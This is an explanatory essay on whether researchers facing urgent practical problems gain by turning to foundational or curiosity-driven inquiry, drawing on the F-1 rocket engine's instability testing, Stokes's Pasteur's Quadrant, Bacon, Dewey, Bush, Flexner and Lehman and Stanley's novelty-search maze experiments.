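# Does Stepping Back to Foundational Questions Help Solve Pressing Problems?

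## What it means for research to be bound to a problem

Researchers facing an urgent practical problem can apply the methods they already have, or they can study more basic questions in the hope that the answers will supply what those methods lack. Scientists and their funders have argued about the merits of the second approach since before the Second World War, and the educator Abraham Flexner and the engineer Vannevar Bush made the best-known cases for it. The question matters for how a government divides its research budget and for what a single scientist should do next, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for both.

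### A rocket engine with a deadline

American rocket engineers faced a choice of this kind in 1962. NASA had promised to land a man on the Moon before 1970, and the first stage of its Moon rocket, the Saturn V, needed five F-1 engines, each with about 1.5 million pounds of thrust. The F-1 suffered from combustion instability, violent pressure swings in the chamber that could wreck an engine in a fraction of a second. Engineers focused on the injector, a metal plate about a metre across that sprays kerosene and liquid oxygen into the chamber. Rocketdyne, which built the F-1, had tried to scale up the injector from its smaller H-1 engine. According to NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (1980), that "just would not work", and on 28 June 1962 instability destroyed an engine during a test.

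In a memo that November, Wernher von Braun, who directed the NASA centre in charge of the rocket, reported that various organisations had studied combustion instability for ten years and none had an adequate understanding of it. Designers therefore had no criteria to follow and were relying on "almost a completely empirical approach". This was slow and expensive, and they learned little from it because a cure for one engine usually failed on the next. Von Braun wanted more research on the process itself and suggested that universities put doctoral students on it, but his superiors wanted the engine on time. In January 1963, after two more engines had been lost to instability, one of his superiors asked whether to start on a backup. The engineers talked him out of it by arguing that it would take effort away from the F-1.

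NASA and Rocketdyne did some of both. The stated objectives of their crash programme, Project First, were to produce a stable F-1 on schedule and to find out what makes engines of this type stable in general. Testing heavily favoured the first objective. Oefelein and Yang (1993), in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, count about 2,000 full-scale tests under the programme, out of some 3,200 in the engine's whole development, and more than 90% of those 2,000 were of variants of a single injector design. Engineers also filmed combustion through transparent chamber walls, theorists at Princeton worked on the mathematics, and test crews set off small bombs inside running engines to see how fast the vibration died away.

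The F-1 injector that NASA approved in January 1965 had wider fuel holes, new spray angles and rearranged baffles, the copper dividers that split its face into compartments. When engineers set off a bomb in the engine to trigger instability, combustion steadied in less than a tenth of a second, compared with more than a second and a half of instability in early tests. NASA's *Solving Combustion Instability and Saving America's First Trips to the Moon* records that 65 F-1s flew between 1967 and 1973 without combustion instability. Yet in 1967 Rocketdyne's William Brennan admitted that the causes of instability were "still not completely understood", and a quarter of a century later Oefelein and Yang still thought the log of full-scale tests was the most reliable guide for a designer.

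The testers got a working engine without the theory that von Braun had asked for, but some of their changes came out of the supporting research. Experiments on the H-1 confirmed that large fuel holes helped, and NASA lists the wider holes among the most important single contributions to stability. Nobody can say how much longer the testers would have needed without that research.

### The terms

A *pressing problem* is a practical problem that somebody wants solved by a deadline. Research is *problem-bound* when the researcher chooses each step for how much it is expected to help solve a problem fixed in advance, as the crews did in most of those 2,000 firings. *Detached inquiry* is research done to understand something, with no use in mind. A *foundational question* is about the basic concepts or laws of a field, such as why burning fuel in a closed chamber starts to oscillate. People can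 ask such a question with a use in mind, so asking one isn't necessarily detached inquiry. Von Braun's doctoral students, for example, would have asked this one to help build rockets.

The *tools at hand* are the methods, instruments, materials and concepts that a researcher already has when the problem arises. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss gave the idea its best-known form in *The Savage Mind* (1962), which describes the *bricoleur*, a French word for a handyman who takes on all sorts of jobs and makes do with "whatever is at hand". His stock is finite and left over from earlier jobs, so it has no particular connection with the current one. Rocketdyne began the F-1 in much this way, with a test stand from previous experiments and an injector design from a smaller engine.

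Lévi-Strauss contrasted the handyman with the engineer, who always tries to get beyond the limits of the tools and materials at hand. He conceded that scientists and engineers must also start from a given body of theory and technique, which restricts the solutions open to them, but he still held that engineers try to get past such limits. People who work on a fixed problem can make new tools on purpose. In the middle of the F-1 crisis, for example, Rocketdyne built a high-pressure test chamber shaped like a slice through the engine so that its engineers could study how the fuel sprayed and mixed. Any argument for leaving a problem therefore has to show not only that the present tools are inadequate, but also that nobody working on the problem would know to build the missing tool or think it worth the time.

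### What research aims at, and what motivates it

"Stepping back" may describe at least two different movements, and the political scientist Donald Stokes gave the clearest reason to think so. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), he criticized the habit of placing all research on one line from "basic" to "applied", which he traced to Vannevar Bush's dictum that basic research goes on without thought of practical ends. Stokes asked whether a piece of work seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use inspire it. Since the answers can vary independently, he replaced the line with a two-by-two grid.

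| | No use in view | Use in view |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek it** | No name from Stokes | Pure applied research (Edison) |

Niels Bohr had no immediate use in mind when he looked for a model of the atom. Thomas Edison was at the opposite extreme. In his talk *Completing the Bush Model*, Stokes tells how Edison heated a filament in a vacuum one night, saw an effect he could not have explained, wrote it down in his notebook and went back to commercial lighting. Stokes suggests that if Edison had stopped to ask what it meant, he might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron. Louis Pasteur fits neither description, and he would belong at both ends of the old line from basic to applied research. He wanted to understand microbes at the most fundamental level because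 silkworms were sick, wine was spoiling and people were dying of rabies.

Stokes meant the answers to both questions to be matters of degree, and a person can move around the square over a career. The young Pasteur, for example, was a crystallographer and belongs with Bohr. All Stokes would say about the fourth box was that it was "not empty". Notre Dame's *Pasteurs Quadrant* offers the example of birdwatching, in which a person wants information without hoping for a deep discovery or a product. Stokes did not rank the boxes. Klahr, in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, points out that Stokes never urged everyone to work as Pasteur did, and never asked governments to favour those who do.

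A researcher in Edison's box who steps back might keep the practical use and start asking why things work, which takes him to Pasteur's box. Von Braun proposed this for the F-1, and Rocketdyne's engineers were still meant to build a rocket engine. Someone already in Pasteur's box might instead keep the question, drop the use, and follow the subject wherever it leads, and only then does his research become detached inquiry. A tinkerer who drops the use without taking up a deep question moves to the birdwatchers' box, where some play in workshops and laboratories probably belongs. Evidence for one of these moves is poor evidence for another. Pasteur's career is a good argument for asking why things work, but not for dropping practical problems like the silkworm diseases he studied.

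By the definitions above, research can have a use in view without being bound to a problem. For example, a chemist may study combustion because engines matter, yet spend a year on a result that will not help any engine now being designed. Motive is also harder to observe than aim, and the people involved may have different motives. Suppose a doctoral student studies unstable flames out of curiosity, with funding from a space agency that wants a rocket. The student's inquiry is detached even though the agency's spending is not. An account of where a discovery came from should therefore make clear whose motive it describes.

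Official statistics define basic research by both aim and motive. OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international guide to measuring research and development, defines it as work that seeks new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena "without any particular application or use in view". Work like the mature Pasteur's has the required aim but not the required motive. The manual does include a category of "oriented basic research", which is expected to produce a broad base of knowledge that will help with current or future problems. But it classifies investigation directed primarily at a specific practical objective as applied research, however deep it goes. A national figure for "basic research" can therefore include a good deal of work that somebody hopes to use and leave out some of the search for fundamental understanding, so it does not measure detached inquiry.

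### Three claims that sound alike

People who speak up for stepping back may be making any of three claims, which differ a great deal in strength.

The *existence claim* is that detached inquiry sometimes supplies the tool that a pressing problem needs. One good case would establish it, but a good case is harder to find than it sounds. The historian has to show that the tool was decisive, that its makers had no use in mind, and that the people working on the problem would not soon have come up with it, or something equally good, themselves.

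The *budget claim* is that this happens often enough for detached inquiry to deserve a share of a society's research effort. Single cases do little to settle this, because the claim is about rates. One needs to know how much detached inquiry people did (including all the work that led nowhere), how many usable tools it produced and how long they took, and what the same money and talent would have produced in problem-bound work.

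That last comparison can mislead, because scientists who choose their own questions may succeed more often only because they chose easier ones. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn came close to making this point in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He writes that the scientist, unlike the engineer, need not choose problems "because they urgently need solution and without regard for the tools available". Scientists take up problems that they have good reason to believe they can solve, and Kuhn thought this was one reason they solve them so fast. He also remarks that "the really pressing problems", such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, may have no solution at all, and that a field can lose sight of socially important problems because its concepts and instruments give it no way to state them. A higher success rate therefore does not show that the same people would have cured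 cancer faster by working on other questions.

The *advice claim* is that a researcher who faces a given problem now should leave it for a while. This is the boldest of the three claims, and the budget claim does not imply it. A society may do well to support many people who follow their curiosity, because now and then one of them will find what some engineer needs. But an engineer who abandons his problem to join them adds only one more searcher to a large crowd, and someone else will most likely make the useful discovery. The advice could also be sound where the budget claim is false, if a month away from a problem helped people see it afresh even though they discovered nothing. A test would compare people who face the same problem with the same tools, some of whom leave it and some of whom stay. The result will depend on the *time horizon*, the time left in which a solution would still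 be useful. In November 1962 NASA had about seven years, which was enough time to complete a doctoral dissertation but, as it turned out, not to develop a new science of turbulent combustion.

### Why a list of successes misleads

Famous discoveries are the easiest evidence to collect for any of these claims, but they are open to *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a strategy only by its successes because its failures left no record. As the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* puts it, "the dead don't often get to tell their side of the story". The standard example is the statistician Abraham Wald's work on damage to military aircraft in the Second World War. Analysts could examine only the planes that came back, so a part with few bullet holes might be one where a hit brought the plane down.

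Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, showed that this bias can create false beliefs about what makes companies succeed, particularly about risky practices. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) explains that firms that take risks tend to perform either very well or very badly, while cautious firms end up in the middle. Anyone who looks only at the top performers will therefore see mostly risk-takers.

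Invented numbers show how this works for research. Suppose 1,000 teams face pressing problems. Of the 500 that stay with their problems, 2 make a celebrated breakthrough, 248 produce a serviceable fix that no one outside the trade hears about, and 250 fail. Of the 500 that leave for detached inquiry, 10 make a celebrated breakthrough that solves the original problem, and 490 find nothing that helps in time. In a book about only these 12 breakthroughs, 10 (83%) would come from teams that stepped back. Since equal numbers left and stayed, leaving would look five times as good as staying. But in the full record, 50% of the teams that stayed found a usable solution, compared with 2% of those that left.

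The book's ten cases are real, so they are still good evidence for the existence claim. The budget claim depends on how many ordinary fixes a breakthrough is worth, a figure the book does not contain. Call it *v*. The teams that left produced 10*v* in total and those that stayed produced 2*v* + 248, so the totals are equal when *v* is 31. Society gained more from the teams that left if *v* is higher than that, and more from the others if it is lower. At exactly 31, the two strategies produce equal value on average, but ten of the book's 12 successes would still come from stepping back, which is Denrell's point about risk. For the advice claim, a team that must have some solution by a deadline will care mostly about its chance of finding one, which is 50% if it stays and 2% if it leaves.

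Engineers' fixes also go missing from the record in the example, and probably in real life, because few people write books about adequate repairs. The F-1 engine is an exception because it helped send people to the Moon. A rocket programme that NASA had cancelled because it lacked a stable injector would probably have left far fewer records, and a historian would find it harder to tell whether its engineers had tested too much or theorised too much.

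## The argument for stepping back, and the objections to it

A list of successes cannot show whether stepping back helps, so its defenders also need a reason to expect that it will. The English philosopher Francis Bacon offered one in *The New Organon* (1620). He distinguished experiments "of fruit", which people carry out to get a particular effect, from experiments "of light", which have no use in themselves but help to discover causes. He thought an experiment of light could never fail because either result would settle the question, though he did not consider inconclusive results. He compared people who stop early to collect practical results to Atalanta, the runner in Greek myth who lost a race because she turned aside to pick up golden apples.

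Later writers supplied more reasons, and together they make an argument with five premises:

1. A pressing problem fixes what counts as relevant for the people working on it.
2. Those people then assemble solutions from the tools at hand.
3. Some pressing problems have no solution that anyone could build from those tools.
4. Nobody can specify the missing tool from within the problem.
5. Detached inquiry supplies such tools at a rate worth its cost.

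If all five are true, a society with pressing problems should pay for some detached inquiry, which is the budget claim. Someone who doubts only the claim about the rate can agree that certain problems can't be solved yet, and will conclude that people must put up with them. The advice claim needs a further premise, such as that a researcher who leaves a problem is more likely to find the missing tool in time than to solve the problem by staying.

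### A problem fixes what counts as relevant

The American philosopher John Dewey (1910) wrote in *How We Think* that "the problem fixes the end of thought" and that the end controls the thinking. A traveller who wants the most beautiful path, for example, will look for different things, and reject different suggestions, from one who wants to reach a certain city. Bacon had complained of the same habit in craftsmen, writing that the mechanic attends only to what bears on his work and will not "stretch out his hand for anything else". Edison is a later example, since he noted down a strange effect in a vacuum and then went back to his lamps.

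Vannevar Bush said much the same of companies in *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his 1945 report on American research policy (reprinted by the US National Science Foundation as NSF 2023). He thought basic science seldom makes satisfactory progress in an ordinary industrial laboratory because preconceived goals and commercial pressure inhibit industry. Stokes adds that Bush expected applied research to drive out pure research wherever people tried to mix them.

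Dewey himself did not see it as a defect that problems steer thought. Without a problem, he argued, ideas drift past as they do in a daydream, and thinking "is not a case of spontaneous combustion". If he is right, a researcher who drops her problem to explore freely may stop making progress.

But Dewey used the word "problem" for anything that perplexes the mind, however slight or useless. One of his examples is a passenger on a boat who wonders what a certain pole is for, though he would reach his destination without knowing. Another is someone who puzzles over how some bubbles move, with no practical purpose. People engaged in detached inquiry have problems in this sense, so Dewey's point gives them no reason to stop.

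A physicist absorbed in bubbles will overlook most of what an engineer would notice, just as the engineer overlooks the bubbles. Any advantage in following curiosity must come from variety, because a thousand people with different questions will not all overlook the same things. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar makes a similar argument in *Ich probiere*, a Scientific American blog post about a discussion among Nobel laureates. Citing the physicist David Gross's remark that nature gives up its secrets reluctantly, he concludes that people should search as widely as they can, because nobody knows in advance where the useful facts lie. This is a reason for a society to support many kinds of curiosity, but a much weaker reason for a single researcher to exchange one question for another.

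### People build from the tools at hand

Lévi-Strauss's handyman, the *bricoleur*, looks through his stock and considers how he could use each item. A block of oak could serve as a wedge or a pedestal. Anyone who must deliver something soon has good reason to work this way, because making a new tool takes time and may fail.

Bacon thought that even when people imagine something new, they draw on what they already know. If somebody had announced, before the invention of guns, a device that could shake down the strongest walls from a great distance, Bacon wrote, people would have tried to improve catapults and battering rams with weights and wheels. Hardly anyone would have thought of a sudden fiery blast, because they had seen nothing like it except perhaps an earthquake or lightning, and would have assumed that nobody could imitate those.

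Industrial laboratories are an obvious counterexample. In Jogalekar's account, the physicist Steven Chu reminded the other laureates that research at Bell Labs, the telephone company's laboratory, was more practical than people suppose. The transistor came out of an urgent need to replace vacuum tubes, and information theory came out of the company's worries about noisy channels. Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar and fierce critic of Bush, adds a military example in *Saving Science* (The New Atlantis, 2016). In the late 1950s and the 1960s, the American armed forces needed computers to do more than existing science allowed, so their research agency funded work at several universities and, in Sarewitz's words, "essentially created computer science as an academic discipline".

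Defenders of detached inquiry can answer that these people had unusually good existing knowledge to build on. The inventors of the transistor relied on quantum mechanics, which physicists had worked out in the 1920s without aiming to improve telephones. Bush similarly attributed the striking medical advances of the Second World War to a large backlog of data from earlier basic research. He called such knowledge "scientific capital", a fund from which people draw practical applications.

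People working on a pressing problem sometimes make new tools, even very general ones, and the military's computer scientists contributed a great deal. So the premise that problem-bound research only uses tools that detached inquiry has made is safe only as a claim about what such researchers tend to do. Deadlines probably strengthen the tendency to rely on existing tools, as the F-1 tests suggest.

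### Some problems need a tool that nobody has

In the preface to his book, Bacon describes a crowd of men trying to move an enormous stone column with their bare hands. When they fail, they send for more men, then pick out the strongest, and finally have everyone oil his arms as athletes do. An onlooker would think them madder at each step, because they need machinery. In 1945, Bush made a similar point about American medicine. He wrote that the country needed more doctors and hospitals, but that they could not be fully useful unless people also learned more about the human body and the nature of disease.

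Few people would deny that such problems exist. No amount of skill or effort would have let a Roman doctor treat diabetes with insulin. But it is hard to recognise such a problem before somebody has solved it, and Bacon's own test does not work. He called it absurd to expect that people could do what nobody has ever done except by means that nobody has ever tried. Yet later in the same book he gives printing as an example of an invention that people overlooked for centuries, although it required nothing obscure. They had only to notice that type takes longer to arrange than a page takes to write by hand but can then print any number of copies, and that a thicker ink will colour the page without running.

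A problem that no one has solved may therefore require a new tool, or it may only require someone to combine the known ones. Von Braun had very strong evidence that his engineers lacked a necessary tool, yet they stabilised the F-1 engine without the theory he wanted. If they had taken the lack of a theory as proof that testing was hopeless, they would have given up too early.

The premise is true but gives little guidance on its own. Someone thinking of leaving a problem needs to know how likely that particular problem is to need a new tool, and a long record of failure is only weak evidence that it does.

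### Nobody can specify the missing tool from within the problem

The argument depends heavily on this premise, because engineers who could say what they lacked could set out to make it and would have no need to leave. Bacon illustrates the premise with silk and the compass. Before silk was discovered, someone who had heard of a thread finer and stronger than linen would have looked for a silky plant or the soft hair of some animal, and people would have laughed at anyone who mentioned a worm. Someone who wanted an instrument for finding north would have tried to improve astronomers' instruments and would never have thought of a piece of metal or stone.

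Bush applied the idea to disease. He thought it "wholly probable" that progress against heart disease, kidney disease and cancer would come from discoveries in unrelated subjects, perhaps to the surprise of the discoverers. So a government that pays only for cancer research may miss the work that will matter most to cancer patients.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi turned this into an argument about who should direct research. In "The Republic of Science" (1962), he imagines a group of people assembling a very large jigsaw puzzle. They will do best if they work in sight of one another, so that each can respond whenever somebody else fits a piece. If they had to wait for instructions from a central authority, the group could achieve little more than one person at the centre could foresee. Polanyi believed that scientists coordinate their work in the same way, by watching each other's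 results. He thought the practical benefits of science were even harder to foresee than its discoveries, and gave an example from his own experience. In January 1945, a BBC radio panel asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any, though the first atomic bomb exploded that July.

The story shows less than Polanyi wanted. While he and Russell were on the air, thousands of people in the American bomb project knew in detail which parts of physics they needed. They had also learned from the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, which was much more specific than anything in relativity, that a bomb might be possible. Polanyi's argument would be stronger with an earlier example. A general who wanted such a weapon in 1930 could not have asked physicists to look for fission, because nobody had the concept.

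Polanyi was arguing against a movement for planned science whose best-known spokesman was the crystallographer J. D. Bernal. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), Bernal held that society should organise research deliberately to meet human needs. He wanted a flexible plan that left room for fundamental work. Such a plan does not require anyone to predict discoveries. For instance, a planner who saw that a country did very little research on nutrition could move people and money there without telling them what to find. Polanyi's puzzle analogy is a strong argument against telling researchers which problem to work on next, but a weaker one against a government deciding how many researchers should work in each field.

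Bush saw a role for planners after a discovery had been made. He credited government coordination with getting penicillin from the laboratory to large-scale production in a fraction of the time it would otherwise have taken. But he wanted universities to leave medical researchers free to follow their own interests, because he thought new treatments usually begin with basic studies.

A different objection is that people often learn which basic question to ask from a practical failure. In Dewey's example, a scientist discovers a fundamental fact about the atmosphere because an ordinary household suction pump raises water only about 33 feet. A layman who believes in a force called suction isn't troubled by this limit, because he supposes that every force has one. The scientist notices that the limit varies with height above sea level, suspects that the weight of the air pushes the water up,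 and tests the idea by pumping the air out of the vessel that holds the water.

Even in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, Flexner (1939) grants that practical difficulties in industry and in laboratories "not infrequently" stimulate theoretical inquiries. He says these inquiries may or may not solve the original problem, but they can open up new subjects. Sarewitz regards this as the normal course of events. He credits efforts to improve steam engines, wine and telephones with giving rise to thermodynamics, bacteriology and radio astronomy.

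A defender of the premise might also use the pump to reply. The pump's failure revealed a gap in people's understanding, but not what they would learn by investigating it. An owner who wanted his pump to lift water higher would have learned that no suction pump at sea level could do so and that he would have to push the water from below, an answer he could not have asked for in advance.

Still, the owner could have asked the question himself and studied the air because he cared about pumps, which is what Stokes calls use-inspired basic research. So the objection weakens the case for detached inquiry but not the case for foundational questions. A defender of detached inquiry would have to claim that some tools are so far removed from any practical failure that only people with no use in mind are likely to find them. Silk and the magnet look like such tools. But Bacon says that people found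 such things by accident, and he argued that people who search deliberately and methodically will on the whole find far more than people who stumble on things while busy with something else.

### Detached inquiry supplies tools at a rate worth its cost

Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, told many stories of curiosity that led to useful results. He credited radio almost entirely to Maxwell and Hertz rather than to Marconi. Another of his examples is Paul Ehrlich, who arrived in Strasbourg as a seventeen-year-old medical student, neglected his dissections and covered his desk with spots of coloured dye. When his professor asked what he was doing, Ehrlich answered "Ich probiere", which Flexner translates as "I am trying" or "I am just fooling". The professor let him go on. A fellow student later used Ehrlich's methods to stain bacteria and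 tell them apart, and Ehrlich himself developed the stains that hospitals used to examine blood.

Flexner admitted that the waste in such a system "looks prodigious", but denied that it was. He wrote that all the waste in developing bacteriology was negligible compared with its benefits. But bacteriology was one of the great successes of the previous century, so this comparison suffers from survivorship bias. A fair comparison would also include the subjects that people spent whole careers on without result.

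He also claimed that the benefits of bacteriology could never have come about if Pasteur, Koch, Ehrlich and the others had been preoccupied with usefulness. Two paragraphs later, he describes Pasteur working on grapevine diseases and brewers' problems, and Ehrlich persistently seeking a cure for syphilis. If these descriptions are accurate, at least two of these scientists accomplished a lot while pursuing practical goals.

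Bush had a better argument. He wrote that although nobody can predict what one basic investigation will yield, it is statistically certain that some fraction of them will lead to highly useful discoveries. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country funds 5,000 projects and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of producing an important tool. The chance that they all fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 5,000 times, or about 0.7%. The country is therefore more than 99% sure of getting at least one tool, and should expect about five, although each scientist will almost certainly produce none. The same facts can thus support the budget claim without supporting the advice claim.

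But a programme can be nearly certain to produce some success and still not be worth the money. In the example, each tool takes an average of 1,000 projects, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of the tools and what else the 1,000 teams could have done. Bush never said what fraction of projects succeed. If it were one in a million, a large enough programme would still be nearly certain to produce something, but each tool would take a thousand times as many projects.

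Vannevar Bush asked for a modest sum. By his figures, American industry and government spent about $309 million on research in 1940, almost all of it applied, while universities and endowed institutes spent about $35 million. He proposed a federal programme of basic research, with some applied research in the public interest, that would cost $10 million at first and perhaps $50 million a year later. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950 after years of debate over his plan. Carnegie Science calls the plan the template for American science policy for the rest of the century.

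According to Sarewitz, federal spending on basic research had reached $38 billion a year by 2012, twenty times the 1953 figure after adjusting for inflation. But Robbert Dijkgraaf, then director of Flexner's Institute for Advanced Study, wrote in his 2017 essay in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* that federal spending on research and development had fallen from 2.1% of the economy in 1964 to less than 0.8%. Both can be right, because Dijkgraaf includes applied research and development and compares the total with an economy that has grown enormously. Neither figure measures what another dollar of detached inquiry would buy. If scientists take up the most promising questions first, another dollar might have been worth spending in 1945 but not in 2012, even though the first few million dollars were a bargain in both years.

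Sarewitz's main and more radical objection is that science advances fastest, and does society most good, when somebody steers it towards solving problems, and that it drifts when nobody does. He thinks technology gives scientists a clear test of their ideas, because they can see whether a device works. Scientists without such a test must judge their progress by one another's papers, and whole fields can go wrong without anyone noticing. He gives the example of Alzheimer's disease. Researchers have bred more than 100 strains of mice to study it, and many compounds slow the symptoms in mice, but American regulators approved only one of the 244 compounds that reached trials between 2002 and 2012, and it does not work very well. Sarewitz also cites a biotechnology company that tried to confirm 53 "landmark" studies and succeeded with six.

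These are serious failures, but they are odd examples of detached inquiry. Researchers who give mice the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease have a practical use in mind, and so do the agencies that fund them. By Sarewitz's own account, they went wrong by studying the animal that suited their methods. That sounds like building from the tools at hand, and a defender of stepping back could quote it with approval. When he mentions research with no obvious use, such as the detection of gravitational waves, he calls its results "magnificent". His evidence supports testing ideas against practice more than it supports giving up research driven by curiosity.

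His evidence for steering is also mixed. The US Army's breast cancer programme let patient advocates help choose which projects to fund. It backed the research that led to Herceptin, one of the most important drugs for the disease, after reviewers at the National Institutes of Health had turned the project down several times. But twenty years later Fran Visco, the patient advocate who had done most to win the money, was deeply frustrated. She asked what there was to show for the $2 billion her coalition had helped bring in. Sarewitz's explanation is that the Army never had the money and control to coordinate everyone else involved. He may be right, but defenders of detached inquiry could make much the same excuse whenever one of their discoveries brings no practical benefit.

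Both sides claim some of the same successes. Google grew out of a project by two graduate students at Stanford, with support from a federal programme on digital libraries. Dijkgraaf counts Google among the successes of fundamental research and thinks the grant may have been the most profitable the government ever made. Sarewitz draws the opposite conclusion, that "technology led; science followed," because the students were studying something that engineers had already built.

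The students who created Google wanted to know how best to find things on the Web, a practical question. The Web began as a way for particle physicists at CERN to share information, so its makers also had a use in mind, but the physicists they served were trying to understand matter. One can credit Google to curiosity or to practical need, depending on how far back one goes and whose motives one considers. Anyone who wants to measure how often detached inquiry proves useful must choose a rule for classifying such cases before looking at the results.

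### Balance, or freedom from use

Flexner wanted scholars to be entirely free of practical considerations, and pleaded for "the abolition of the word 'use'", though he made an exception for schools of engineering and law. He also said that practical benefits were not his real justification, since a poem or a mathematical truth needs no justification beyond the satisfaction it gives. Evidence about how often such work brings practical benefits can't refute that defence, but the defence gives a person with a pressing problem no reason to step back.

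Bacon and Dewey asked for less than this. Bacon wanted experiments of light "at first, and for a time". His method moves from experience to causes and then to new works, and he held that the proper goal of the sciences is to give human life new discoveries and powers. He valued practical works more as guarantees of truth than for the comforts they bring, which puts him close to Sarewitz. He objected to interrupting inquiry for early practical gains, as Atalanta interrupted her race for the apples, but he never suggested giving up the practical goal.

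Dewey warned practical people not to "tether one's thoughts to the post of use with too short a rope". He thought preoccupation with use narrows their outlook so much that it defeats itself in the long run. But he called this a matter of "limits, of degrees and adjustments", and he also denied that theoretical thinking is a higher type than practical thinking. He thought a person who can do both is better off than one who can do only one.

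A researcher who followed Bacon or Dewey would still aim to solve the problem but would not require each step to bring a solution nearer. Her work would fall between problem-bound research and detached inquiry. This proposal is more modest than Flexner's, and it avoids several of the objections because she can still start from a practical failure and test her ideas against practice.

### Which premises are empirical

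The claim that a problem determines what counts as relevant is partly true by the definition of problem-bound research. But psychologists can test in the laboratory whether people who work this way miss useful things that others would notice. They can also observe how far people stick to familiar tools when a better one is available. One good historical case is enough to show that some problems need a tool nobody has, but it takes far more evidence to say how common such problems are or how to recognise one in advance.

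The claim that nobody can specify the missing tool is partly true by logic alone, because anyone who could describe a new idea completely would already have it. But people rarely need a complete description. A chemist can start testing dyes with only "something that kills bacteria and spares the patient" in mind, even though that names no substance. How often a rough description is good enough is a question of fact, and the answer may vary by field. Researchers can use models of search to find the conditions under which aiming at the goal will fail, and historical cases to check whether those conditions ever held.

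How often detached inquiry produces tools is an empirical question, and the hardest of these to answer by measurement. Even a perfect measurement would not settle whether the tools are worth pursuing, because that also depends on how much weight to give a cure in forty years compared with a partial remedy next year.

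## What models of search say about aiming straight at a goal

Computer scientists can test how aiming at a goal affects a search, using problems simpler than designing a rocket engine. They write a program that searches for a solution, run it dozens of times directed toward the goal and dozens of times without that direction, and count the successes. Historians cannot make a similar comparison for the stable rocket engine, because they cannot rerun the engineers' search without the deadline.

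### Dead ends near the exit

Suppose a visitor to a hedge maze carries a device that shows her distance from the exit, and she takes only steps that reduce it. She soon reaches a dead end with one hedge between her and the exit. Every step out would take her farther away, so under her rule she has to stay. The dead end is a *local maximum*, a position better than everything near it but not the best there is. Trying harder won't help her, because distance from the exit is a poor guide to the route, even when the device measures it correctly.

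A measure of progress like hers is a *deceptive objective*, because following it leads a search away from the *stepping stones*, the steps needed to reach the goal. Some stepping stones look like a move backwards. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) give the example of a Chinese finger trap, which grips your fingers when you pull them apart and releases them only if you first push them together.

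They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable search that follows the objective will not reach it in a reasonable time. By that definition, people usually learn that a problem is deceptive by failing to solve it, so the concept is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they also offer the rule of thumb that the more ambitious the objective, the less information a rising score provides. For example, if two-legged robots learning to walk are scored on distance, one that falls as far forward as it can will beat one that has begun to swing its legs but topples at once, although the second is closer to walking.

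### Searching for novelty

Lehman and Stanley proposed not scoring progress at all. They tested the idea on simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had six sensors for the distance to the walls, four for the rough direction of the exit, and a small neural network that turned the readings into movements. To find a network that could steer a robot out, an evolutionary algorithm tested a population of networks, scored each one, made altered copies of the high scorers, and repeated the process many times. In the goal-directed version, a robot scored higher the closer it was to the exit when time ran out.

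*Novelty search* keeps the algorithm and changes the score. The experimenter begins by choosing a behaviour measure, which is a description of what each robot did. Lehman and Stanley used only the spot where the robot stopped, so two robots stuck in the same corner counted as the same even if they had taken different routes. The program then works out how crowded the area around that spot is. If μ₁ to μₙ are the *n* nearest stopping points of other robots, the *sparseness* at a point *x* is the mean distance to them:

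ρ(*x*) = [dist(*x*, μ₁) + dist(*x*, μ₂) + … + dist(*x*, μₙ)] / *n*

In the maze, "dist" is the square of the straight-line distance. If *n* were 2, a robot that stopped in a popular dead end beside the exit, with neighbours 1 and 3 units away, would score (1 + 9)/2 = 5. A robot that stopped in an empty corner far from the exit, with neighbours 10 and 20 units away, would score (100 + 400)/2 = 250, so the algorithm would be much more likely to copy the second robot.

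The neighbours come from the current population and from an *archive*, a permanent record of earlier robots whose stopping points were novel enough at the time to pass a threshold. Without an archive, the population could drift back to a corner it had already explored and earn high scores there again. The program also checks whether each robot has reached the exit, but uses the result only to end the search.

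Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with the goal-directed version and with a version that picked robots to copy at random. In their hard maze, a robot has to pass through areas much farther from the exit than the dead ends are.

| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-directed search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs, after 18,274 trials on average | 40 of 40 runs, after 56,334 trials on average | 21 of 40 runs |
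| Hard | 39 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 runs | 2 of 100 runs | Not reported |

In the hard maze, selecting robots by their distance from the exit worked no better than selecting them at random. A further test helps explain why. Lehman and Stanley ran novelty search again but described each robot only by its distance from the exit. This version solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, far fewer than the original version. A robot at a useful stepping stone now had the same description as one in a dead end equally far from the exit.

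Novelty search also did better with the walking robot. Over 50 runs, the robots it produced walked 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for goal-directed search, and the best walked 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8.

### When the walls come down

Novelty search did much worse when Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the maze, which let robots wander out into a large empty space (last row of the table). It fell from 39 successes in 40 runs to 5 in 100. Goal-directed search succeeded in 2 of 100 runs in the open maze, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a closed maze there are only so many places to stop, and a robot can reach a new one only by getting better at steering past walls. Once the walls were removed, a robot could stop somewhere new just by heading off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about mazes.

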